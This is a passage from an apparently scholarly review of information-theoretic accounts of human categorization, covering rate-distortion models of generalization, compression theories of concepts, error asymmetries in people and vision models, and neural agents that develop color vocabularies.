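Apart from a constant, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her probabilities and q(x̂) × exp(−beta × L(x,x̂)), rescaled to add up to 1. A divergence is smallest when the two distributions are identical, so her best probabilities are

p(x̂|x) = q(x̂) × exp(−beta × L(x,x̂)) / Z(x).

The optimal naming system has the same form, with the divergence between meanings as the cost.

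Shepard measured generalization by comparing errors with correct responses:

G = √{[p(x̂|x) × p(x|x̂)] / [p(x|x) × p(x̂|x̂)]}.

If people identify each of two tones correctly 80 percent of the time and mistake it for the other 10 percent of the time, G is 0.125. When the optimal probabilities go into this formula, the frequencies q and the scaling factors Z cancel. If correct responses cost nothing and errors in both directions cost the same, what remains is

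G = exp(−beta × L(x,x̂)).

Generalization therefore falls exponentially with the cost of confusing two stimuli. Shepard's law follows only if this cost is proportional to distance. Suppose G is 0.5 for stimuli one unit apart. At two units, it is 0.25 if the cost is proportional to distance, but about 0.06 if the cost is proportional to squared distance. Sims's derivation doesn't specify which of these costs a person should minimize.

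Sims applied the theory to nine published data sets in which people identified tastes, colors, shapes, line lengths, loudness, musical timbres, consonants, vibrations on the skin and the stiffness of objects. For each data set, he estimated the penalty for each kind of error from the confusion matrix, which records how often people gave each response to each stimulus. The model reproduced both the confusion probabilities and the exponential curve with a typical error of just over 0.01, on scales from 0 to 1.

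These fits are weaker evidence than they look. For any confusion matrix without empty cells, if we define the distortion of each response as −ln [p(x̂|x) / q(x̂)] and set beta to 1, the formula for the optimal observer gives back exactly the same matrix. Every such pattern of errors is optimal for some set of distortions, and the exponential curve follows automatically. A good fit is therefore evidence only to the extent that the method restricts the distortions.

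Sims's other tests do restrict them. In one experiment, people identified consonants through six levels of noise. Sims assumed that noise reduces the information that gets through but leaves the costs unchanged. Since −beta is the slope of the rate-distortion curve, the theory predicts how steeply generalization falls at each noise level, with no parameters left to adjust. The measured slopes were close to the predictions. In another experiment, people earned points for identifying the loudness of tones, and in one condition they lost more for overestimates than for underestimates. The costs inferred from their errors were clearly asymmetric only in that condition.

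Sims also treated the JPEG algorithm as an observer that confuses one shade of gray with another. JPEG is designed to penalize errors in coarse patterns more than errors in fine detail, so the penalties for its confusions are known. These confusions also became exponentially rarer as the penalty increased. The law therefore doesn't require a mind, but this result isn't evidence that people compress information well, because engineers designed JPEG to do so.

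### Atoms, prototypes and exemplars

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what a concept is. Atomists such as Jerry Fodor think it is an unstructured symbol that refers to a class of things. Prototype theorists think it is a summary of the class, such as its central tendency. Exemplar theorists think it consists of memories of individual members. In *The Information-Processing Perspective on Categorization*, Martínez (2024) argues that efficient compression can produce all three kinds of concept.

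His first example is a world of 4,000 things that differ in two measurable features, such as length and weight, and form four round clusters of equal size. An agent has to store or transmit what it encounters, and distortion is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. With no information, the agent's best guess is the center of all 4,000 things, and the average squared distance is about 30.6. With 2 bits, it drops to 1.93, which is roughly the scatter within the clusters.

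The best code at 2 bits has four signals, one for each cluster, and the receiver decodes each signal as the center of its cluster. The signals are atoms, meaning single symbols without parts, but the decoding relies on prototypes. An agent with 40 signals, used unreliably so that they still carry only 2 bits, does no better. Above 2 bits, however, no finite set of signals is optimal in this world. Martínez suggests that concepts can be atoms partly because they convey only the gist of a class.

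A second world has nine yes-or-no features, such as having wings or laying eggs. Each feature matches the same hidden yes-or-no cause 95 percent of the time. Transmitting all nine features exactly takes about 3.6 bits, but a single bit reduces the share of wrong features from 50 percent to 5 percent. The agent signals whether most of the features are present, and the receiver reconstructs all nine as present or all nine as absent. The signal therefore tracks the hidden cause, even though the agent never observes it.

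Other assumptions lead to other kinds of concepts. If things are spread evenly through the space instead of forming clusters, there is no limit to the number of signals an optimal finite set can have. If only the distance from one point matters, as with the hole in golf, the best categories are rings around that point, and the center of a ring doesn't represent its members. Prototypes are therefore efficient only for some combinations of world and task.

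Martínez shows that atoms and prototypes are compatible parts of one code. But atomists also use symbols to explain how thoughts refer to things and combine into more complex thoughts. An account of compression doesn't address either, so the dispute remains open on those points.

In an experiment by J. David Smith and John Paul Minda (1998), people learned to sort 14 stimuli with six binary features into two categories. Most members of category A had features close to 000000, and most members of category B were close to 111111, but each category had one exception that looked like it belonged to the other, such as 111101 in category A. People at first put the exceptions in the wrong category and later learned the right one. Prototype models always get the exceptions wrong, while exemplar models don't reproduce the early mistakes. Smith and Minda concluded that people switch from prototypes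 to exemplars.

Martínez's account does not require a switch. He adds the category label to each stimulus as a seventh feature, treats all 14 stimuli as equally likely, and measures distortion as the share of features reconstructed incorrectly. At about 1 bit, the best code conveys little more than whether a stimulus has mostly 0s or mostly 1s. The receiver reconstructs the label from this information, so it mislabels both exceptions. As the rate rises, the code can treat the exceptions separately, and the receiver labels them correctly more often. At 3.8 bits, which is enough to identify each of the 14 stimuli, there would be no errors.

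The model has no adjustable parameters, but it predicts only the general pattern, not people's actual error rates. It also assumes that learning increases the rate, which nobody measured in the experiment. Because every stimulus comes with its label, the model can't predict how people would classify a new one.

### Compression in human concept learning

Imel and Zaslavsky (2024), in *Optimal compression in human concept learning*, fill that gap. Their learner represents each training stimulus x by a concept c. Complexity is I(X;C), the information that concepts carry about the training stimuli, so words and listeners play no part in it. The learner minimizes complexity plus beta times the expected distortion, which is a weighted average:

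distortion = alpha × error in predicting the label + (1 − alpha) × squared distance between features.

When alpha is 1, only labels count and the problem becomes the information bottleneck, while an alpha of 0 makes only features count. For any alpha, each concept's features are the average of the stimuli it represents. When beta is 0, one average represents all the stimuli. As beta rises, the number of distinct concepts grows until each training stimulus has its own, so the same equations move gradually from prototypes to exemplars.

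The equations don't specify how to classify stimuli outside the training set, so Imel and Zaslavsky tried three strategies, in which learners assign each new stimulus either to the nearest concept or to several nearby concepts with different probabilities. In one of the probabilistic strategies, learners also reclassify the training stimuli in the same way.

The model was tested on three classic experiments. In the first, people sorted drawings of rocket ships with four binary features. They confidently classified the prototype of one category even though they had never seen it during training. The best version of the model, which classified all stimuli afresh, explained 93 percent of the variance in average responses. Assigning new stimuli to the nearest concept instead failed to capture people's confidence about prototypes.

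The second experiment used 16 ellipses that differed in brightness and width. The best version of Imel and Zaslavsky's model explained 82 percent of the variance, while two older models each explained over 99 percent. Imel and Zaslavsky still prefer their model because it has a lower, and therefore better, score on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the number of parameters minus twice the logarithm of the likelihood. Their model scored 18.58, and the older ones scored 86.6 and 109.28. But a model that fits at least as well as theirs could score 68 points worse only if it had at least 34 more parameters, which is more than twice the number of stimuli. The scores were probably calculated from different likelihoods, in which case they can't be compared.

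The third experiment used six tasks that Shepard and colleagues devised in 1961. To imitate learning, Imel and Zaslavsky raised beta gradually and recorded the errors at each value. The model mostly ranked the tasks by difficulty as people do, but Task 2 was not easier for it than Tasks 3, 4 and 5, as it is for people. Task 2 has a short rule that involves only two of the three features, such as "small and white, or large and black". Its categories bring together dissimilar things, so grouping stimuli by similarity helps little. The task would count as easy under a measure based on description length, like the one linguists have applied to quantifiers and modals.

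These results are weaker evidence for compression than the model's two parameters, alpha and beta, would suggest. The best strategy differed between the rocket ships and the ellipses, so choosing it afterwards gives the model extra flexibility. The fits also use average responses, which can hide differences between people, as pooled color names can.

A rival account fits some of the same data with nearly the opposite goal. In *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026) describe a learner that builds a hierarchy of concepts, choosing those that have the most mutual information with the features of its examples. The approach builds on Corter and Gluck's measure of a category's usefulness. They report that it explains several classic experiments at least as well as older models do, including the studies behind the rocket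 ships and Smith and Minda's exceptions. Imel and Zaslavsky's account favors keeping the information between stimuli and concepts low, whereas this learner maximizes it. Success on these experiments therefore doesn't establish that people try to limit this information.

### Who gets mistaken for whom

People judge a robin to be more like a bird than a bird is like a robin. Classification errors can be asymmetric too, as when an observer often mistakes cats for dogs but rarely dogs for cats. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, compared such asymmetries in people and vision models. They used about 83,000 human responses to photographs from 16 categories, altered in 12 ways, including lower contrast, rotation and added noise. The models had classified the same kinds of altered images. They included three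 standard networks and several versions of another network trained on distorted pictures.

Let C(i,j) be the share of images of category i that an observer assigns to category j. There are 120 pairs of categories, and Caglar and colleagues describe their asymmetry by three measures:

- Breadth is the share of pairs in which C(i,j) and C(j,i) differ at all.
- Strength is the average size of the difference in those pairs.
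- Overall asymmetry compares the differences with the errors themselves. It is 0 if all confusions are equally common in both directions and 1.41 if every confusion goes only one way.

| Group | Breadth | Strength | Overall asymmetry | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | 0.042 | 1.04 | 0.56 |
| Standard networks | 0.45–0.46 | 0.12–0.15 | 1.32–1.34 | 0.50–0.52 |
| Networks trained on one distortion | 0.50 | 0.030 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
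| Networks trained on a mixture of noise | 0.58 | 0.025 | 1.01 | 0.78 |

People and the standard networks are about equally accurate, but the networks' errors are concentrated in a few categories, which vary with the alteration. One network, ResNet-152, answered "dog" too often for one type of distortion, and "bottle", "chair" and "clock" too often when the images kept only fine detail. People's errors are more evenly spread, and the category with the most errors changes less from one alteration to another.

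The difference in strength is the most convincing result. It holds for every individual observer, with values from 0.024 to 0.043. Using fewer trials tends to inflate strength, so the small number of trials per person can't explain people's low values.

Breadth is much less reliable because it counts even the smallest difference, so it rises with the number of trials. When Caglar and colleagues reduced the pooled human data to the number of trials one observer completed, breadth fell to 0.33, about the same as for a typical individual. They accept that the high figure describes the group, not an individual.

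Training on distortions reduces the networks' overall asymmetry to the human level, but the networks have fewer asymmetric pairs than people do. Caglar and colleagues regard this as a third way of organizing errors. The pattern may partly reflect accuracy, because these networks make about half as many errors as people, and halving all the errors in a confusion matrix also halves the strength of its asymmetry.

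Fifteen other models, including vision transformers and CLIP, which learns from images and text together, were also more asymmetric than people. But the comparison of breadth and strength used about 308 trials per category for people and about 77 for each model, which exaggerates the difference on both measures. All of these models date from 2022 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current systems.

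### Slope, curvature and area

To connect errors with compression, Caglar and colleagues estimated a set of costs from each confusion matrix, using Sims's method. They then calculated the optimal observer for those costs at 50 values of beta, which traces a curve of information against expected cost. They summarize the curve by three numbers:

- The slope is the typical number of extra bits needed to lower the expected cost by one unit.
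- The curvature is the variance of the slope along the curve. They interpret a low value as a sign that performance declines gradually and a high one as a sign of sudden collapse.
- The area under the curve is their measure of efficiency, with larger values counting as better.

Efficiency means something different in the color studies, where a language is efficient if it lies close to the best possible curve. Here the curve is already the best possible one for the costs fitted to an observer, and a larger area means that more information is needed to keep the expected cost down. Area therefore describes the fitted costs, not how close the observer comes to an optimum.

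The companion paper *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) compared the curves of people and 18 vision models. Most types of model had steeper slopes and higher curvature than people, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. CLIP, for example, was about as accurate as people but had a steeper and more curved trade-off. Vision transformers as a group were the exception, with curvature indistinguishable from that of people. Training on noise or a single distortion reduced curvature below the human level.

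The link between these numbers and directional errors is weaker. More asymmetric networks usually had a smaller area, but mostly because they were less accurate. With accuracy controlled, only the networks trained on a range of distorted images showed a reliable association that didn't depend on technical choices, and among these, more asymmetric networks had a larger area. Caglar and colleagues therefore rely on simulations with known costs. Weak asymmetries spread over many pairs increased the area, and strong ones concentrated in a few categories reduced it, even with accuracy controlled.

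### What a fitted cost function can hide

The companion paper concludes that people and models follow a common principle of lossy compression, partly because the fitted observers reproduce the confusion probabilities with typical errors of only 0.010 to 0.032. But every confusion matrix is optimal for some set of costs, so a person or model that compressed badly could also be fitted well, using costs that match its confusions.

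Another problem is that the errors don't determine the scale of the costs. Doubling an observer's costs and halving beta leaves the errors unchanged, but it halves the slope of the curve and doubles its area. Caglar and colleagues fix the scale by making the same prior assumptions about everyone's costs. The fit still tends to assign higher costs to more accurate observers, because higher costs produce fewer errors in the formula. Some of the relationship between area and accuracy is therefore built into the method.

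Errors alone can't show whether the costs are asymmetric. For example, mistaking a cat for a dog and mistaking a dog for a cat might each have a cost of 1, and correct answers a cost of 0. Adding 1 to the cost of every response to a dog, including the correct one, raises the cost of mistaking a dog for a cat to 2, twice that of the opposite error. Behavior stays the same because the added cost doesn't favor any response, and the shape of the curve doesn't change either. The method chooses between these descriptions by assuming that correct answers have almost no cost and that costs are close to symmetric unless the data suggest otherwise.

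In the simulations, when errors flowed into a few categories, the correlation between true and estimated cost asymmetries was about zero, and more trials didn't help. When asymmetries were weak and widespread, the correlation reached 0.44 in the condition with the strongest asymmetry and the most trials. The method is therefore worst at recovering the kind of costs that Caglar and colleagues attribute to the networks. Their measures of breadth and strength avoid this problem because they come directly from the confusion matrices.

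Each matrix also records behavior at only one level of difficulty, so the rest of the curve is a prediction about what the observer would do with more or less information. Curvature is particularly sensitive to the range of beta, which can change its size by up to four orders of magnitude, though the ranking of observers stays similar. A stricter test would estimate the costs from mildly altered images and use them to predict errors on badly altered ones, as Sims did with consonants in noise. The companion paper moves toward this test by comparing curvature with how accuracy declines as images get worse, and finds that the relationship depends on the type of distortion.

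## Artificial agents that invent color words

Surveys of existing languages can show that color vocabularies are efficient, but not what made them efficient. Researchers have therefore built pairs of neural networks that start without a vocabulary and have to name colors for each other. The researchers know everything that goes into such a simulation and can change one factor at a time.

In the color reference game, one network, the speaker, receives a color and sends a single symbol from a fixed list. A second network, the listener, uses the symbol to identify the color, either from a few candidates or from the whole palette. The symbols have no meaning at first, but training adjusts both networks to improve the listener's answers, and over many rounds the symbols come to function as color words.

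### Picking one of two colors

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained a speaker and a listener network on the 330 WCS chips. The speaker had three hidden layers of 1,000 units each and assigned a probability to each of 1,024 words, so it could have a separate word for every chip. The listener was much smaller, with a hidden layer of five units. It received the word and two chips, and had to pick the target over the distractor. The networks were trained only on success in this game, with no explicit reward for simplicity. Training took about 6 million rounds on average.

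Chaabouni and colleagues varied the difficulty by setting a minimum distance between the two chips. At the 50th percentile, for example, the chips were at least as far apart as the median pair in the palette. They tried seven levels, from the 20th percentile (hard) to the 80th (easy), to imitate communities that need finer or coarser distinctions. They ran the game from 20 random starting points at each level and kept the 60 agent pairs, out of 140, that succeeded in at least 95 percent of rounds.

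They then sampled 25 words from the speaker for each chip, much as the WCS surveyed about 25 speakers per language. They scored the results with the 2018 information bottleneck (IB) model, treating all chips as equally likely. That model assumes a speaker who is uncertain about the color, but the networks received each chip's exact coordinates, so this uncertainty entered only the scoring. Like Mollica and colleagues, they measured inefficiency as the straight-line distance from the IB curve.

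The networks' vocabularies lay close to the curve, and their inefficiency was within the range of human languages. Their complexity ranged from 0.84 to 2.8 bits, which is much the same range as human languages. A separate word for every chip would have required about 8.4 bits. Harder games led to somewhat more complex vocabularies, but no two levels of difficulty differed significantly. No pair of networks settled on a two-word vocabulary, even when two words were enough to solve the game, and Chaabouni and colleagues have no explanation for this.

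The networks may have developed simple vocabularies because the game required nothing more complex. To test this, Chaabouni and colleagues used a standard algorithm to sort the chips into soft clusters, treated each cluster as a word, and looked for the least complex set of words that gave perfect results with a Bayesian listener.

| Minimum distance (percentile) | Complexity of simplest perfect clustering | Complexity of most successful networks | Success of those networks |
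|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.39 | 2.50 | 95.5% |
| 50 | 3.75 | 2.68 | 98.8% |
| 80 | 3.12 | 2.24 | 98.8% |

The networks' vocabularies were much less complex than the perfect clusterings. But the clustering algorithm doesn't search for the simplest perfect vocabulary, so a simpler one may exist. More complexity would also have helped the networks little, since even in the hardest game another 2.9 bits would have prevented an error in fewer than one round in 20.

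### Blending words during training

Chaabouni and colleagues suspected that the vocabularies stayed simple because the speaker had to send discrete words. They could test this because their training method lets the speaker send a blend of words during training. The share of each word in the blend is

y = softmax[(g + log p) / τ],

where p contains the speaker's word probabilities, g is random noise, and softmax converts the results into positive shares that add up to 1. The temperature τ controls the blending. Suppose the speaker gives two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Leaving out the noise, the blend is 80 to 20 at a temperature of 1, 57 to 43 at 5, and 53 to 47 at 10. As the temperature approaches zero, almost nothing but the first word remains. A listener can learn more from the exact proportions of a blend than from a single word.

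Chaabouni and colleagues compared the main experiment's temperature of 1 with temperatures of 5 and 10, and with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method in which the speaker sends one whole word even during training. They scored every speaker on whole words. REINFORCE produced the simplest vocabularies, and complexity rose with temperature until it exceeded that of any attested human language. At a temperature of 10, the vocabularies were also clearly less efficient.

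They conclude that discrete words act as a bottleneck that keeps vocabularies simple and efficient. Comparing temperatures gives cleaner evidence for this than comparing with REINFORCE, which also changes how the networks learn. But the inefficiency at high temperatures may partly come from a mismatch between training and scoring, because a speaker that has learned to convey colors through proportions of several words loses that information when it has to choose one word.

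The size of the networks doesn't explain the simplicity, because larger speakers developed even simpler vocabularies, though only when the words were discrete. But discrete words don't guarantee human levels of complexity. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) trained pairs of networks that always used discrete words, in a game where the listener had to find the color among all 330 chips. Many of the resulting vocabularies were more complex than any in the WCS. The narrow range that Chaabouni and colleagues found therefore also depends on the game and other details of training.

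### What the networks owe to human vision

Chaabouni and colleagues argue that efficient color categories don't depend on constraints specific to human biology. Their networks have no vocal tract or human memory limits, so the result is good evidence that efficiency doesn't require a human tendency to save effort. It is much weaker evidence that efficiency doesn't depend on human perception, because the networks receive colors as coordinates in CIELAB, a color space that approximates human vision. The researchers also use CIELAB distances to choose the listener's distractors and to score the vocabularies.

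If the networks received colors as bees see them, they might well develop categories that are efficient for bees but would probably look inefficient when scored in CIELAB. The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that, given human color similarity, communication between quite different learners can produce efficient categories.

Some older simulations rely more obviously on human perception. *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* describes the Category Game, in which a color is a single number representing its wavelength. The modelers supply a function that gives the smallest difference the agents can notice at each wavelength. This function and the population size are the model's only parameters, so researchers can change the agents' perception and see how the categories are affected.

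Communication may not be necessary for color categories. De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, point out that infants and several animals treat color categorically. They looked for color categories in a network that had only learned to recognize objects in photographs. Human vision still influences what such a network learns from, because ordinary photographs record color in three channels designed for human viewers.

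A position near the IB curve also doesn't show that the networks divide colors as people do. Carlsson and colleagues quote the supplement to Chaabouni's study, which says that the networks' categories "depart to some extent" from human ones. To see how often vocabularies can be efficient but unlike human ones, they generated 800 vocabularies of three to ten words, with randomly placed categories and a complexity within the WCS range. About 38 percent did not closely resemble any WCS language, with a gNID of more than 0.29 from even the closest one. Yet these vocabularies tended to be more efficient than the real ones.

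The random vocabularies in the 2018 study were less efficient than real languages. Its results may differ from those of Carlsson and colleagues because it gave each category its own random spread, while they gave all the categories in a vocabulary the same spread. Whether or not this explains the difference, the efficiency of the networks' vocabularies is weak evidence of where their category boundaries lie.

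### Reconstructing the color from the word

Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020), in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, gave the listener a harder task. It receives only the word and has to choose among all 330 chips. Both networks then earn a reward of

exp(−0.001 × d²),

where d is the CIELAB distance between the listener's choice and the speaker's color. A choice 8 units away earns 0.94, one 26 units away earns about half a point, and one 50 units away earns 0.08. Near misses therefore count for a lot, and the reward itself tells the networks which colors look similar to people.

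The speaker could use up to 50 words. Kågebäck and colleagues varied how many it used by adding random noise to the colors before the speaker received them. More noise led to fewer words. The researchers compare this to talking about trees whose color changes over time, where very exact color terms would be of little use.

The researchers measured efficiency much as in the older model that counts words, and the networks' information loss closely followed that of WCS languages with the same number of terms. But their category maps matched much less closely. The table gives average similarities on the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical maps and about 0 for maps that agree only by chance. The last row uses categories that a clustering algorithm derived directly from CIELAB distances, without any communication.

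| Comparison | 3 terms | 6 terms | 9 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human languages with each other | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Human languages with networks | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Human languages with CIELAB clusters | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

At every vocabulary size from 3 to 11, the clusters resembled human categories more closely than the networks' categories did. The networks' resemblance to human categories could therefore have come from the CIELAB color space rather than from the game.

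The networks' color categories matched human ones least well when the networks used few words. Human languages with small vocabularies separate light colors from dark ones, but the networks mostly did not. Kågebäck and colleagues suggest that the noise was partly responsible. It was equally strong in all three dimensions of CIELAB, but the chips vary least in lightness, so noise would obscure that dimension first. People may also have a greater need to distinguish light from dark. The order in which new categories appeared during training didn't match the human order well either.

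Kågebäck and colleagues also compared training on discrete words with training on continuous messages, and the resulting maps resembled human ones about equally. They added noise to the continuous messages, which pushed the speaker to put almost all the weight on one word. Noise can thus limit the information in a message much as discrete words do. This limit may matter more than the form of the signal, which would reconcile the result with the importance that Chaabouni and colleagues attach to discrete words.

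### Adding a cost for complexity

In these games, simplicity is a side effect of noise or of the training method. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, made it an explicit goal. One of the authors is Noga Zaslavsky, who led the 2018 color study. Their agents maximize

λU × expected utility − λI × expected divergence − λC × I(M;W).

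Utility is success in the task, such as picking the right color. The other two terms, expected distortion and complexity, come from the 2018 color model. Low distortion means communication is informative. The three λ values set the weight of each goal.

Utility and informativeness can favor different words. In Tucker and colleagues' example, a passenger must tell an inattentive driver which way the car is pointing. If the only task is to drive straight, the two most useful words mean "straight" and "veering". But "veering" covers almost every direction, so the driver learns little from it. The two most informative words would each cover half of all directions, as *left* and *right* do. These would help less with driving straight but more with other tasks, such as turning.

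The complexity of a network's messages is hard to calculate during training, so Tucker and colleagues devised a method called the vector-quantized variational information bottleneck (VQ-VIB). In its main version, it works in three steps:

1. The speaker converts the color into a bell-shaped distribution over a continuous space.
2. It draws a random point z from that distribution.
3. It sends the nearest vector from a learned list, and this vector serves as the word.

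Since the word depends on the color only through z, it can't carry more information about the color than z does. Tucker and colleagues therefore penalize an upper limit on the information in z, which is the average divergence between the speaker's distributions and one fixed standard distribution. If the speaker used the standard distribution for every color, the penalty would be zero and its words would convey nothing about the color. As the distributions for different colors move away from the standard, the words can convey more, but the penalty grows.

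For the color experiment, Tucker and colleagues took the need distribution and the noise in the speaker's perception from the 2018 study. The listener reconstructs the color from the word and then uses this reconstruction to choose between the target and a distractor. The agents were trained with a low penalty for complexity, which was then raised in small steps. As the penalty rose, the agents merged their words, and their vocabularies moved down the IB curve through the whole range of complexity found in the WCS. At one point, they had five color words, and their vocabulary resembled that of Ifugao, a language of the Philippines.

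| Vocabularies | gNID from human languages | Efficiency loss |
|---|---|---|
| VQ-VIB agents | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Agents trained on utility alone, unrelated symbols | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Agents trained on utility alone, words as vectors | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Optimal IB systems | 0.18 | 0 |

The gNID is the average distance between each human language and the most similar artificial vocabulary. The agents trained on utility alone came fairly close to the limit of efficiency but developed categories quite unlike human ones. When Tucker and colleagues also trained agents with unrelated symbols on the other two goals, those agents did about as well as the VQ-VIB agents. The improvement in color naming therefore comes mainly from the goals rather than from representing words as vectors.

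Tucker and colleagues also conclude that their agents are more human-like than the optimal IB systems, but a difference of 0.03 is weak support for this. The 0.18 equals the figure from the 2018 study, which chose the optimal system for each language by its efficiency score. Tucker and colleagues instead chose the most similar system for their agents, which can only lower gNID. They also gave the agents some help that the IB systems did not have, a small penalty for using many words evenly, because this penalty made the vocabularies more human-like at a given level of complexity.

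The agents' goals include both sides of the IB trade-off, so it isn't surprising that they end up near the IB curve. The experiment shows that two agents can reach efficient, human-like categories by playing a game, without anyone calculating the optimal system for them, but not that human communities have a separate pressure against complexity. Carlsson and colleagues argue that an explicit penalty on complexity may be unnecessary if each generation has to learn its words from the last.

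Penalizing complexity seems to matter for agents of this kind. *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2022), which tested VQ-VIB agents in a similar color game, reports that matching each human language required gradually increasing the penalty. Tucker and colleagues found a related pattern with 25,000 photographs that English speakers had named. They compared distances between the agents' words with distances between GloVe embeddings, which are vectors that represent English words. The two sets of distances agreed best when the agents' words were about as informative as the English names, and agreed less when the agents' words were more informative.

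### Agents that start with English words

The agents described so far invent their words from scratch, and the speaker in the reconstruction game doesn't know which other colors the listener might confuse with the target. People inherit a vocabulary and adapt it to the situation. They may call a color *green* when the alternatives are gray and blue, but *sage* when the alternatives are other greens.

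In *NeLLCom-Lex*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2025) trained agents on about 12,400 rounds of a game in which English speakers had successfully identified one of three colors with a single word. The agents then played the game with each other. In the full version, the speaker sees all three colors in both stages. Zhang and colleagues define a word's informativeness as 1 divided by the average CIELAB distance between the colors it names, so narrower words score higher. This differs from accuracy in the information bottleneck, which also depends on how often speakers need each color.

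The speakers learned to use narrower words when the other colors were similar to the target, but the effect was only about a quarter as strong as in people. Playing the game expanded their vocabulary from about 13 words to 34, compared with 49 in the human data. It also made their use of color words less like that of English speakers. The game rewards any convention that two partners share, whether or not an English speaker would understand it. The average color that the agents used a word for was 20 CIELAB units from the human average before the game and 47 units afterward. For a color that a person had called *sage*, one agent said *olive* before the game and *purple* afterward.

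Zhang and colleagues also varied what the agents needed to distinguish. Some played only with similar colors, some only with very different ones, and some with an equal mixture. Agents that had practiced on similar colors used *pink* for a much narrower range than those that had practiced on different ones, and adapted their words more to the context. But the groups' vocabularies hardly differed in size or overall informativeness, and agents that had only needed coarse distinctions didn't develop the expected coarse vocabulary.

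A follow-up by Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, examined the shape of the categories. A category is convex if every color between its members also belongs to it. The researchers measured convexity as the share of colors within a category's outer boundary that carry its name, averaged over all words. They suspected that agents develop scattered categories by adapting too closely to one partner, so the researchers let some speakers play with 30 listeners in turn. They also repeated examples of rare English words during the first stage, until each word had at least 100 or 200 examples.

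| Training | Words used | Informativeness | Convexity | Distance from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English examples only | 14 | 3.18 | 0.60 | 10 |
| Game with 1 listener | 32 | 2.62 | 0.24 | 40 |
| Game with 1 listener, rare words repeated to 200 | 43 | 2.74 | 0.20 | 27 |
| Game with 30 listeners | 22 | 2.38 | 0.31 | 49 |
| Game with 30 listeners, rare words repeated to 100 | 30 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 38 |
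| People | 49 | 2.78 | 0.32 | – |

Playing the game made categories much less convex, and adding listeners partly reversed this. Zhang and colleagues consider the combination of 30 listeners and moderate repetition the most human-like overall. The table supports this only if convexity is weighted heavily. Agents with one listener and more repetition were closer to people in vocabulary size and informativeness, and their words stayed closer to English.

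Convexity is also hard to interpret here, since people score only 0.32. In this game, several words can fit the same color, and *green* scores lower if speakers call some colors in the middle of its range *sage*. An agent with few words avoids such overlaps, which probably explains why agents scored highest before they had played.

The benefit of more listeners also has two possible explanations. A speaker with many partners may have to avoid private conventions. Alternatively, because all speakers had the same total amount of training, those with 30 listeners spent only a thirtieth of it with each one and had less time to develop a private convention with anyone. Giving every pair the same amount of practice would help separate these explanations.

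## Learning across generations as a source of efficient categories

The agents in most color games start without a vocabulary, but children learn color words from older speakers. Efficient categories could therefore come from how people use words, how they learn them, or both. In a 2012 commentary, Stephen Levinson asked how vocabularies become efficient and suggested that repeated learning might be part of the answer.

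Semantic categories might be efficient because people who misunderstand each other change their words until they communicate successfully. Another explanation is that learners prefer simple systems, with few words and tidy categories. Learners might instead prefer efficient systems, and keep useful distinctions even if they never had to communicate. Or learning might keep vocabularies simple while communication keeps them informative.

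### What a chain of learners can reveal

Researchers use iterated learning to study learning separately from communication. One person studies examples from a naming system and then names a whole set of items. Some of those names become the examples for the next person, and so on. Each learner sees only part of the system and must guess the rest, so the learners' preferences can gradually reshape it.

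Suppose there are only two naming systems, one with compact categories and one with scattered ones. Before seeing any examples, learners give the compact system a probability of 60 percent. Each learner then sees two examples, and each example has a 70 percent chance of pointing to her teacher's system and a 30 percent chance of pointing to the other.

If learners apply Bayes' rule and pick a system at random according to the resulting probabilities, the compact system is in use 60 percent of the time in the long run. If they always pick the more probable system, they choose the scattered one only when both examples point to it. A compact system then becomes scattered with probability 0.3², or 0.09, and a scattered system becomes compact with probability 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. In the long run, the compact system is in use 0.51/(0.51 + 0.09), or 85 percent, of the time.

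The result for learners who pick at random holds for any number of systems. Let π(h) be the probability they give to system h in advance, and d the examples they see. If the teachers' systems already follow π, the next generation will have system h with probability

Σ p(d) × [p(d|h) π(h) / p(d)] = π(h) × Σ p(d|h) = π(h),

where the sums run over all possible sets of examples. The distribution therefore stays the same.

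Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik cite both results and note that no comparable result predicts the outcome of chains of neural networks. Even for ideal learners, the outcome of a chain doesn't show how strong their bias was, because a weak bias can produce a strong regularity.

### From random color terms to familiar ones

Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013), in *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, ran such chains with people. Each chain started from a random division of the World Color Survey (WCS) chart into categories with made-up names. Each participant studied some labeled chips and then named all 330, and these answers supplied the examples for the next participant. The main results come from five 13-generation chains, which allowed between two and six terms. The categories became increasingly regular and came to resemble those of WCS languages,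 although the participants never used the words to communicate.

The experiment is good evidence that learning can produce familiar color categories from a random start. But the participants already spoke a language with color words, and they may have used its categories when they had to guess. So the result doesn't show that people without such words would have produced the same systems.

Imel, Culbertson and colleagues (2025), in *Iterated language learning is shaped by a drive for optimizing lossy compression*, scored the chains with the 2018 information bottleneck (IB) model. The systems moved toward the IB curve, though not in a straight line, and became more similar to the optimal systems. Imel and colleagues also compared the last system in each chain with 1,000 versions with its names shuffled. In all but two chains, the real system was more efficient than every shuffled version.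 As with containers, this test is easy to pass, so the steady fall in efficiency loss over the generations is better evidence.

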